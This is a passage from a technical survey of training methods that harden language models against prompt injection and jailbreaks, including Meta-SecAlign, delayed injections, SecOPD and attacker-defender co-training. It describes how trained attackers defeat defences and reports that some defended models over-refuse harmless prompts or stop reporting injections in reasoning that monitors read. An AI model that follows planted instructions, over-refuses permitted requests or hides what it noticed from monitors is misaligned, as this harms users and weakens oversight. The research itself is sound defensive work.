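Meta-SecAlign thus blocks almost all attacks from an attacker trained against the undefended model, but few from one trained against Meta-SecAlign itself. Its weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can train such an attacker. The pattern was similar but weaker when Shilov and colleagues applied the same training recipe to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The attacker trained against the defended model succeeded 85% of the time, while those trained against other models succeeded 27% to 46% of the time.

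Shilov and colleagues found that an optimised attack with access to the weights needed about as much computation to succeed on half of its goals against the defended version of GPT-OSS-20B as against the undefended one. The low attack success rates of 2024 therefore seem to be due in good part to the attacks available at the time.

### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

Meta-SecAlign-70B performs almost as well as the original Llama when a prompt contains a single question. It does much worse when the prompt first shows solved examples, a common way to indicate the required format. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 92.2% with no examples, 2.0% with one and 68.0% with eight. The original model scored at least 93% in all three cases. Meta-SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead of the final question, even though the whole prompt was marked as trusted.

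Meta-SecAlign also has trouble with multi-turn conversations. Shilov and colleagues wrote three-turn conversations with an independent task in each turn and untrusted data in one of them. The original Llama completed at least 97% of the tasks. When the data was in the second turn, Meta-SecAlign completed only 43% of that turn's tasks. In one conversation, it was still writing a Pad Thai recipe after the user had moved on to asking why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie.

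Shilov and colleagues blame the narrow training data, which contains only single-turn requests. The order of the instructions may also matter. In every training pair, the instruction to follow comes before the one to ignore. Varying where the instruction to ignore appears within the data doesn't change that order, so the model may partly have learned to follow the first instruction it sees. More varied data would probably help, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge.

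### Delayed injections

Single-turn training also leaves a security gap. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied planted instructions that tell an agent to act only after a later event, such as an everyday remark from the user. They ran 2,002 matched pairs of episodes in AgentDojo. The episodes in each pair shared the same malicious goal and document, and differed only in the timing given in the instruction. An attack succeeded if the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted.

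| Model | Immediate injection | Delayed, acted in first turn | Delayed, acted in second turn | Delayed, either turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

Meta-SecAlign stopped every immediate injection, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded, all in the second turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues explain that by then the planted instruction is part of the conversation history, and the newest message is a harmless one from the trusted user. The planted text has presumably not moved and may still be labelled as untrusted data, but a trusted message now follows it, which never happens in SecAlign's preference pairs.

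The obvious remedy is to add such cases to the training data. Szczepaniak and colleagues continued Meta-SecAlign's DPO training with 1,200 pairs in which the preferred behaviour was to ignore the delayed instruction. They kept some of the test triggers out of these pairs to test whether the training generalised. The ASR fell from 11.8% to 9.6% after 50 training steps, but rose to 9.7% after 100 steps and 10.4% after 150. The improvement at 50 steps is small, but too large to be chance. A larger and more varied set of pairs might do better, but these results give little reason to expect that more DPO of the same kind would quickly solve the problem.

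Separate classifiers that screen documents before the agent reads them had the opposite weakness. After training on delayed injections, two of them reduced the ASR of delayed attacks from 34.3% to 7.5% and 8.1%, measured on a slightly different set of episodes. However, they let 12.9% and 8.0% of immediate attacks succeed, whereas Meta-SecAlign stopped them all. Combining a classifier with a trained defender therefore makes sense, although the classifiers were tested on attacks from the same generator as their training data.

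### LocalAlign: rejected answers that are nearly right

SecAlign's rejected answers are usually easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. In an example from Gong, Liu and Wang, the model is given a weather forecast and a question whose correct answer is "True". A typical SecAlign attack adds an unrelated sum, so the rejected answer is "98". A real attacker is more likely to want a plausible wrong answer, such as "False" in this example or a recommendation for a different product. Meta-SecAlign can learn to reject "98" without learning much about resisting plausible wrong answers.

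LocalAlign therefore looks for harder pairs. It starts from a model that already has Meta-SecAlign's training and proceeds as follows:

1. The model answers the user's real request from clean data. This becomes the preferred answer.
2. A language model writes a new instruction that concerns the same data and a similar task but has a different answer.
3. The defender answers the new instruction directly. This becomes the rejected answer.
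4. LocalAlign plants the new instruction in the data and trains the defender on the pair with a modified form of DPO.

Writing each attack takes one call to a language model. Optimising the planted text against the defender during training would follow classical adversarial training more closely, but Gong and colleagues estimate that it would take about 31,900 GPU-hours. Normal training took 2.5 hours on two GPUs, so the optimised version would need roughly 6,400 times as much GPU time.

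The modification to DPO gives each pair its own β. Let dᵢ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under the current policy, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of d within the batch. Then

$$\beta_i=\beta_0\exp\!\left[\lambda\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu-d_i}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

Pairs that the model separates poorly get a larger β, and the tanh function stops any one pair from dominating. Gong and colleagues describe this as stronger pressure on the hard pairs, which is true only at first, because in DPO a larger β also makes the pressure fade sooner. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the initial pressure, but once the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected response's by more than about 8.8, the pressure is weaker than it would have been at 0.1.

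The table shows the highest attack success rate (ASR) among several handwritten attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. AlpacaFarm resembles the training data, unlike Qasper (questions about research papers), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several passages) and InjecAgent.

| Defence | AlpacaFarm | Qasper | HotpotQA | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 83.0% | 74.0% | 81.1% |
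| Meta-SecAlign | 1.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 13.5% |
| LocalAlign | 0.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

Meta-SecAlign's low attack success rate on familiar tasks (1.4%) therefore did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. LocalAlign did much better, but its attack success rate on HotpotQA rose to 23% when the attackers adapted their wording to the defended model.

Both parts of the method seem to matter. The ASR was 20% on both Qasper and HotpotQA with the new pairs but ordinary DPO, and 27% and 24% with the old pairs and the modified DPO. Removing only the tanh function raised the ASR on Qasper from 7% to 27%, a large effect that is hard to explain because the function only limits extreme weights.

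Training on nearly right answers can make the preferred answer less probable, a risk that SecAlign's pairs largely avoid. Razin and colleagues' analysis implies that this is more likely when the two answers in a pair are similar, and "True" and "False" are much more alike than a function and a fact about dinosaurs. Usefulness fell by at most two points on five benchmarks compared with Meta-SecAlign, but sometimes by more compared with the undefended models. The Llama model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, though most of that drop had already occurred with Meta-SecAlign.

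### Heads of Security: the same pairs with fewer adjustable weights

Shilov and colleagues' own defence, Heads of Security, keeps SecAlign's preference pairs and DPO loss but trains only a few gates added to each attention head, a component that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The gates scale the head's attention to trusted text, untrusted text and formatting tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, this means training 46,080 numbers, compared with 349 million for Meta-SecAlign. The gates have no effect if a prompt contains only one type of token.

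The strongest trained attacker succeeded 1% of the time against this version of Llama and 10% against the corresponding version of GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 82% and 85% against the SecAlign versions. Scores on prompts with solved examples stayed close to the original model's. Since the preference pairs and the loss were nearly the same, Meta-SecAlign's weaknesses cannot come from DPO alone. Training hundreds of millions of parameters can produce a shortcut that fits the data, whereas the gates can do little except redirect attention.

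The low ASRs partly reflect a problem with the attackers. The one trained against the defended GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so GRPO gave it little to learn from. It ended up weaker against that model than the attacker trained on the SecAlign version, which achieved the 10% ASR. An attacker with access to the weights still succeeded on half of its goals, using about three times as much computation as it needed against SecAlign. The gates also make some agents complete fewer tasks when there is no attack. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, the Llama model's completion rate without an attack fell from 33.7% to 18.3%.

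### SecOPD and a defender trained with GRPO

DPO treats each answer as a whole, which is awkward when an answer is partly right. Suppose a user asks what biodiversity is, and the document contains a planted request to add a sentence about winter. A model may explain biodiversity correctly and then add the sentence. That reply does not fit SecAlign's pairs, in which one answer addresses only the real request and the other only the planted one. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with Meta-SecAlign's recipe replied exactly this way.

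SecOPD stands for secure on-policy distillation. The defender writes a reply z to the attacked input. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the teacher, then reads the same request with the injection removed and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. The advantage of token t is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}},z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x_{\mathrm{attacked}},z_{<t}).$$

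If both models assign a word in the explanation of biodiversity a probability of 0.6, its advantage is zero. If the defender assigns the first word of the planted sentence a probability of 0.5 but the teacher assigns it 0.001, its advantage is about −6.2. Training therefore discourages the planted sentence and leaves the explanation alone. The method needs neither a judge nor a rejected answer. In effect, the KL penalty becomes the whole objective, with the clean input as the reference.

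Peng and colleagues compared SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign's DPO recipe and with GRPO for training Qwen3.6-27B. For GRPO, half of the inputs contained injections, and a judge rewarded replies that did not follow them and penalised those that did. The other half were clean and counted only towards the KL penalty.

The first two columns of results below come from SEP. For the fixed attacks, an example counts as a success for the attacker if any of six attacks works. For the trained attacker, which uses Yin and colleagues' method, it counts as one if any of ten attempts works. The last column averages seven tests of usefulness.

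| Defence | SEP, fixed attacks | SEP, trained attacker | AgentDojo, fixed attack | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88% |
| Meta-SecAlign recipe (DPO) | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88% |

GRPO resisted injections better than DPO in all three tests, but it made the model less useful. The reward probably explains much of this drop. A poor answer that ignored the planted instruction earned the same reward as a good one, and helpfulness on clean inputs earned nothing. Rewarding helpfulness, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, might have prevented much of the drop in usefulness, so the drop is weak evidence against GRPO in general.

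The comparison between GRPO and SecOPD is also flawed because the two trained on different mixes of injections. GRPO's data contained a larger share of attacks that imitate the end of the task, which makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to token-level feedback. Yet GRPO did worst on this type of attack, with an ASR of 9.7% compared with 0.0% for SecOPD, so a lack of training examples cannot explain that weakness.

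GRPO can find the faulty part of a mixed reply by comparing replies within a group, though with more noise than SecOPD. Peng and colleagues argue that it cannot, which is true if each reply is considered alone. But suppose half the replies in a group explain biodiversity and stop, while the other half also mention winter. The explanation appears in both halves, so the pushes on it largely cancel out, whereas the planted sentence about winter appears only in the penalised half. GRPO learns nothing if every reply in the group contains the planted sentence.

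SecOPD's lead is also smaller for agents than for text. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the fixed attack succeeded 24.8% of the time against SecOPD and 3.8% against GRPO. Across all of AgentDojo, the model trained with Meta-SecAlign's recipe completed 90.7% of user tasks while under attack, compared with 79.8% for SecOPD and 79.2% for GRPO. The trained attacker worked only on SEP's text tasks, and the results pair each defender with the attacker trained against it. Heads of Security was most vulnerable to an attacker trained on a different defence, so SecOPD's 9.0% may underestimate what a trained attacker could achieve.

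Training a model to answer as though an injection were absent can also stop it from mentioning the injection. Peng and colleagues warn that SecOPD's reasoning contains no sign that the model noticed the injection, which could make a monitor that reads this reasoning less effective. Shilov and colleagues measured a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B by asking it to summarise emails and report any planted instructions. The original model reported 11.0% of them, and the version with Heads of Security reported 3.1%.

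## Training attacker and defender together: shared models, separate models and preference pairs

SecAlign trains the defender against fixed attacks, and attackers trained against the finished model can defeat it. In co-training, the attacks change as the defender learns. Designers must decide whether one model plays both roles and whether one side's gain has to be the other's loss.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

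In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to attack and defend. Their method, Self-RedTeam, gives the model different instructions for each role. The attacker receives a plain request, harmful or harmless, from WildJailbreak. It disguises the intent of a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious. The defender then answers the rewritten request without seeing the original. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes. Half of the requests go to the defender unchanged, so that it also practises on plain ones.

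The judge is WildGuard, the classifier that labels harm and refusal separately. The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harmful replies and another for refusing harmful prompts but not harmless ones. If each part has a weight of 1, the defender earns +2 for refusing a harmful prompt, −2 for answering it harmfully, and 0 for a harmless reply that does not refuse. For a harmless prompt, it earns +2 for answering and 0 for refusing. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. Both roles also earn reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns some for preserving the intent of the original request.

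Paulus and colleagues later described Self-RedTeam as using GRPO, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues used REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO that also has no value model. It generates one output per prompt instead of a group. Its advantage for token t is the reward minus a KL penalty summed over the rest of the output,

$$A_t=R-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

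which the trainer then normalises across the batch. No compute goes to waste on groups with identical scores. However, the baseline takes no account of how hard each goal is, so a failed attack on a nearly hopeless goal gets the same penalty as a failed attack on an easy one.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that normalising the two roles' rewards separately was critical. Suppose a win pays +1, a loss pays −1 and the defender wins 90% of the time. The defender's average reward is 0.8 and the attacker's is −0.8, so the average over both is zero. Normalising the rewards together would reinforce almost everything the defender writes and discourage almost everything the attacker writes. With separate normalisation, a rare successful attack has an advantage of +3 and a failed one only −0.33.

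### What the equilibrium argument proves

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of their game, the defender replies safely to every prompt. They assume that an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a safe reply earns at least 0, and a refusal is always safe. The proof is by contradiction:

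1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium is −1.
3. By refusing everything, the defender would average at least 0. It could therefore do better by changing its policy, so this was not an equilibrium.

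The result concerns safety as the judge measures it, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues say clearly that it does not show that training will reach an equilibrium. They treat the additional rewards as constraints on the players, so the guarantee covers only attackers that satisfy those constraints. The proof also omits the KL penalty and assumes that each player can choose its policy freely, which is not possible when both roles share the same weights.

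Another gap is that the proof treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas a language model samples its replies. For sampled replies, the same steps show only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If a good safe reply earns +1, the defender could be unsafe up to half the time on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. The theorem is a reason to train both sides, but it does not guarantee that a trained model is safe.

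### How well self-play worked

Self-RedTeam made all five models in the study safer. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on jailbreak prompts and a win rate for general usefulness for the largest model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. "Defender only" means training on a fixed set of attacks. The runs in the last two rows also included ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's own answers to harmless requests.

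| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | AlpacaEval 2, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 8.3% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 4.6% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with fine-tuning | 8.4% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 6.4% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Self-play's advantage over training on fixed attacks was clearest on WildJailbreak, the source of the training requests. Self-play alone also made the model much less useful, probably because WildGuard's labels do not measure quality, so a poor answer to a harmless question gets the same reward as a good one. Fine-tuning restored the usefulness but reduced robustness somewhat, eliminating self-play's advantage on DAN.

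Multi-turn attacks remained a weakness. X-Teaming, in which one model plans a conversation and another carries it out, succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 88% of the time before training and 80% after. The small improvement is not surprising, because Self-RedTeam trains only on single messages.

The attacker also benefited from a changing opponent. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, who used separate models, similarly found that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained on.

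### Whether the roles should share weights

Sharing a model saves memory. Self-play used no more GPU memory than training only the defender, though it took 44% to 48% longer because the attacker has to write its prompts. Paulus and colleagues object that the same weights have to learn different behaviour for the two roles. A model trained to refuse as a defender may also refuse to write attacks. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. That seems too strong, since writing a deceptive question differs from answering one, and Self-RedTeam did make its shared models safer. However, anyone who obtains a shared model also gets a model trained to write attacks.

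*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measures the conflict directly. For each of 500 episodes, it compares the attacker's and defender's gradients on the shared weights of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average cosine similarity was −0.0083, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The difference from zero is far too large to be chance, but the conflict is tiny. If two gradients of equal length have this similarity, their sum is only about 0.4% shorter than if they were unrelated.

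Noise in single-episode gradients pulls the measured similarity towards zero, so the conflict over a whole training run may be larger. The measurement also comes from a single checkpoint. *Reflections and Fragments* avoids the conflict by giving each role its own low-rank adapter on one frozen model. The adapters add few parameters, and the two updates cannot cancel because they change different weights.

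### MTSA: taking turns over whole conversations

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses separate attacker and defender models and updates them in three rounds. In each round, the two models hold conversations of up to five turns, then both train on the results. To build a preference pair, the researchers go back to one point in a conversation, sample an alternative message and let the conversation run to its end. The preferred message is the one that leads to the better final outcome, so a harmless-looking opening can be preferred because of what it makes possible later.

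The attacker trains on these pairs with DPO. The defender uses a different loss, which keeps the size of the difference between outcomes. If r and r′ are two replies at the same point s, and R and R′ are the rewards at the ends of the conversations that follow, the loss is

$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right)-(R-R')\right]^2,$$

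where π_old is the defender from the previous round and η controls how far it may move. This resembles IPO, but IPO aims for the same gap between the log-ratios on every pair, while here the target is proportional to the difference in reward. A pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 has a target five times as large as a pair with 0.5 and 0.4.

After three rounds, the final attacker's success rate was 74.5% against the original Zephyr-7B and 23.5% against the trained version. The training also reduced the success rate of RedQueen, a separate multi-turn attack, from 57.5% to 19.5%. Guo, Li and colleagues did not test a defender trained against a fixed attacker, so it is unclear how much alternating between training the attacker and the defender contributed. Their over-refusal figures also conflict. The false-refusal rate on XSTest falls in their results table, but they report an increase of 5.62%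 in the text.

### AdvGame, step by step

Paulus and colleagues, most of them at Meta, update both models in the same training step. Their method, AdvGame, starts from WildJailbreak's plain requests, like Self-RedTeam. Let s be a request and c its class, harmful or benign. One step then goes as follows:

1. **Attack.** The attacker receives s and c and writes two new versions of the request, x₁ and x₂. For a harmful request it tries to get an answer, and for a benign one it tries to get a refusal.
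2. **Faithfulness check.** A judge decides whether each version keeps the meaning of the original. If neither does, the trainer drops the request. If only one does, it wins the attacker's comparison automatically.
3. **Defence.** The defender sees only the new version, without s or c, and writes two replies to each faithful one.
4. **Defender's pair.** The judge compares the two replies to the same version. For a harmful request the better deflection wins, and for a benign one the more helpful answer wins.
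5. **Attacker's pair.** The judge compares x₁ and x₂ by looking at the winning reply to each, with the criteria swapped. For a harmful request, the version that drew the more compliant reply wins.
6. **Update.** Both models train on their pairs with DPO.

Because step 5 uses the winning replies, the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one. Paulus and colleagues found that this helped a little.

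A deflection engages with the user without giving the dangerous details, for instance by explaining general concepts or suggesting a related safe topic. The judge scores a flat refusal at 3 to 5 out of 10 and a good deflection at 8 to 10. It is instructed to ignore whether the request is harmful. In one example from its instructions, a user asks how to bake a chocolate cake. A full recipe scores 0, and a vague reply that still gives the oven temperature scores 6.

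Both models use the standard DPO loss with β = 0.1. The defender takes the rewritten request as input and outputs replies, while the attacker takes s and c as input and outputs rewritten requests.

Averaged copies of the models in training write the attacks and replies. Each copy is a running average of its model's recent weights, updated after every training step. Paulus and colleagues report a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each update. The weights in it are then about 19 steps old on average. Their printed formula instead keeps only 5% of the old value, which would make the copy almost identical to the current model. Averaging had a large effect in their experiments, which suggests that they used the normal meaning.

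### Why the attacker's reward is not the defender's loss

In a zero-sum version of AdvGame, the attacker would gain whenever the defender did badly, so it could win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. The defender would then learn to withstand confusing inputs instead of plausible ones. Swapping the criteria removes this shortcut, because the attacker then needs a compliant reply to a harmful request, and gibberish doesn't count as one.

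The objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. In the example with weights of 1, a gibberish reply to a harmful prompt raises the attacker's reward from −2 to 0. A gibberish reply to a harmless prompt doesn't raise the reward, because WildGuard would presumably label the reply harmless and not a refusal. Paulus and colleagues did not report a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so their argument for swapping the criteria rests more on reasoning than on a measured difference.

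They prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium. The proof assumes a tabular policy, one that can set the probability of every output to every input independently. With the KL penalty, the defender then has one best way to reply to each possible prompt, regardless of how often the attacker sends it. Given those replies, there is also one best attacker.

Real models share weights across all inputs, so training may not find this equilibrium. The ideal defender in the proof also knows the original request and its class. Suppose the attacker turns a would-be poisoner's request and a hiker's request into the same question about which mushrooms are poisonous. The ideal defender can deflect the first and answer the second, but the real defender receives the same text both times.

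The derivation of the attacker's loss has a smaller gap. It averages the judge's preferences across possible replies as log-odds, while training on sampled verdicts averages them as probabilities. If the judge favours an attack with 99% probability for one pair of replies and 50% for another, the attack's target probability is 91% when averaging log-odds and 74.5% when averaging probabilities, though the preferred attack is the same either way.

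### AdvGame's results

The table shows ASRs for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first three rows use ready-made jailbreaks. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite each attack based on the defender's responses, and GCG uses the defender's gradients to find an effective string of characters. The last two rows show how often the model answered harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness. Higher is better for both.

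| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
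| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Benign compliance | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame made Qwen far more robust than Self-RedTeam did against readable attacks, but no more robust against GCG, which produces unreadable strings. This is consistent with the training, where the KL penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary language. Paulus and colleagues say they did not aim to stop unreadable strings.

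The comparison favours AdvGame in some respects. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 768 GPU-hours (48 hours on 16 GPUs), whereas Liu, Jiang and colleagues needed about 8 to 16 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU. For Llama, Paulus and colleagues trained their own Self-RedTeam model from the published code, and it seems to be worse than the original. It answered 72.8% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts, compared with the 93.6% that Liu, Jiang and colleagues reported for theirs, although the two groups judged the replies differently.

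Llama did much worse than Qwen on two measures. DAN prompts still succeeded 42.0% of the time, and the model stopped answering almost 30% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. On XSTest, where single words make a safe question look dangerous, it improved from 84.4% to 88.0%. The defender thus seems to have learned to refuse prompts more for being written like jailbreaks than for containing words that sound dangerous.

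Paulus and colleagues blame a weak attacker, which for Llama was a copy of the model altered to stop refusing. They think it wrote too few convincing harmless prompts in jailbreak style for the defender to learn to tell them from harmful ones. Adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data should help, as it did in *WildTeaming at Scale*, but Paulus and colleagues left them out to study the attacker-defender game by itself.

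Latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal states instead of its prompts, reduced DAN's attack success rate to zero on the older Llama 3 8B and roughly matched AdvGame on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The resulting model answered 68.0% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts, about as many as AdvGame, but only 62.0% of XSTest's safe questions, and it scored 20.7 on Arena-Hard. AdvGame's advantage for Llama was therefore mostly in usefulness.

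The trained attacker is useful by itself. With ten tries per goal, it succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench goals against the original Qwen model and on 11.3% against the defender it had trained with. Paulus and colleagues did not test the finished defender against a new attacker trained to attack it, the kind of test Meta-SecAlign failed.

### Which parts of AdvGame matter

Paulus and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, and compared DPO with IPO and GRPO. The table gives the ASRs for Qwen. "Together" means the judge reads both replies before deciding, and "separately" means it scores each reply without seeing the other.

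| Update rule | Judge reads replies | Source of outputs | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| DPO | Together | Averaged copy | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| IPO | Together | Averaged copy | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| DPO, fixed attacker | Together | Averaged copy | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| DPO | Separately | Averaged copy | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
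| DPO | Together | Current model | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | Separately | Current model | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| GRPO | Separately | Averaged copy | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 |

Training the attacker helped, but it made the smallest difference, much smaller than changing the judge or the source of the outputs. A defender trained against a fixed attacker, which had learned only to write in the required format, was almost as robust on HarmBench, but its ASR on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% when the attacker was trained too. AdvGame would apparently keep most of its gain over the original model even if the attacker never improved.

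Paulus and colleagues conclude that DPO and IPO outperform GRPO, which was unstable in their training runs. But their main DPO and GRPO runs also differ in the judge and the sampling. When DPO used a judge that scored replies separately, as GRPO did, its ASR on HarmBench was almost the same as GRPO's, and it did worse than GRPO on WildJailbreak and better on DAN. When DPO sampled from the current model, as GRPO did, it did worse than GRPO on two of the three tests, even with the judge reading the replies together. The differences in judge and sampling are therefore large enough to explain the whole gap on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. A DPO run with both of GRPO's settings would be a better comparison, but the paper does not report one.

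The update rule still matters because it determines which settings work. Sampling from the averaged copy helped DPO greatly but left the GRPO model worse than the untrained one on HarmBench and DAN. GRPO needs fresher outputs than DPO, partly because its clip limits what it can learn from tokens whose probabilities have changed since sampling. AdvGame also returns the averaged copy as its final defender, so averaging may have improved the DPO model directly, apart from any effect on the samples.

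With Llama, neither method was better at both resisting attacks and being helpful either. The GRPO model had a lower ASR than the DPO model on HarmBench (1.7% vs 7.4%), on DAN (0.3% vs 42.0%) and under GCG (9.4% vs 24.4%). But it went further towards refusing everything suspicious, answering only 45.6% of harmless jailbreak-like prompts, and its Arena-Hard score was 20.7, half that of the DPO model.

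Outside safety, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings and rewards might help GRPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues have since used GRPO with more detailed rewards to train both attacker and defender stably.

### Comparing two replies or scoring each one

With DPO, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 30.8% to 8.5% when the judge read the replies together instead of separately. Paulus and colleagues think that separate scores are easier to exploit. In their runs, the judge that scored replies separately gave higher and higher rewards while the benchmarks showed a less safe model. A 7-billion-parameter judge likewise gave higher rewards than a 32-billion-parameter one. They acknowledge that rewards from different judges are not directly comparable, so the benchmark results are the better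 evidence.

Other research, however, has found problems with pairwise comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave replies features that appeal to a judge without making the replies better. These features changed the outcome in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of absolute scores. A policy in training could learn to add the same features. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's scores for two replies differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average, yet the model still picked winners when it had to choose. On many questions where the scores hardly differed, repeating the comparison often changed the winner.

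Random changes of this kind do little harm to DPO. Suppose two replies are equally good and the judge picks each half the time. Let m be the margin of the first over the second, and s₁ and s₂ the gradients of their log-probabilities. The average DPO step is then in the direction

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[\Lambda(-m)-\Lambda(m)\big](s_1-s_2),$$

which is zero when m = 0 and otherwise pushes m back towards zero. The flips add noise but no consistent preference. The features that Tripathi and colleagues studied are more dangerous, because they favour the same kind of reply every time.

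The way AdvGame's judge works makes these findings easier to reconcile. In the template that Paulus and colleagues print, the judge reads both replies and scores each from 0 to 10, and the reply with the higher score wins. Their experiment therefore compares scores given side by side with scores given in isolation, whereas Tripathi and colleagues compare scores with preferences. Reading the replies together may make the scores more consistent with each other, and scoring each reply may limit the influence of superficial features.

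GRPO can also use scores given side by side as rewards. When Paulus and colleagues tried this, their Qwen model was safer than with separate scores but noticeably less useful. They prioritised usefulness and used separate scores for the main GRPO run, so their comparison with DPO does not include the lowest ASRs that GRPO reached.

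## Training attacker and defender together with GRPO on both sides

Paulus and colleagues preferred DPO in AdvGame partly because GRPO was unstable. Their experiments could not show whether GRPO itself or the judge and sampling they used with it caused the instability. Five other projects have trained both attacker and defender with GRPO, and all five produced more robust defenders.

### AdvGRPO's co-training

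Bullwinkel and colleagues give the attacker a head start by using a model that has already completed the attacker-only training described earlier, while the defender is an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When they started both models from scratch in earlier experiments, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Almost every attack then failed, which left little variation in reward for either model to learn from.

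Co-training then repeats two phases:

1. For ten steps the attacker trains against a frozen defender.
2. For ten steps the defender trains against a frozen attacker. Half of each batch consists of harmful AdvBench goals, which the attacker turns into attacks. The other half consists of plain harmless requests from WildJailbreak, which go to the defender unchanged.

On a harmful goal, the defender earns 1 − A, where A is the attack reward. On a harmless request, the judge rates from 0 to 10 how well the answer matches the request (a) and how detailed it is (d), and the defender earns ad/100. An answer rated 9 for match and 8 for detail earns 0.72, while a vague one rated 9 for match and 2 for detail earns 0.18.

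The reward for harmful goals measures only the absence of harm. Gibberish doesn't match the attacker's goal, so A is zero and the defender gets the full reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues prevent one such exploit by setting the reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in a reply to an English request are non-Latin. Otherwise, the method relies on the harmless half of the batch to keep the defender's answers sensible.

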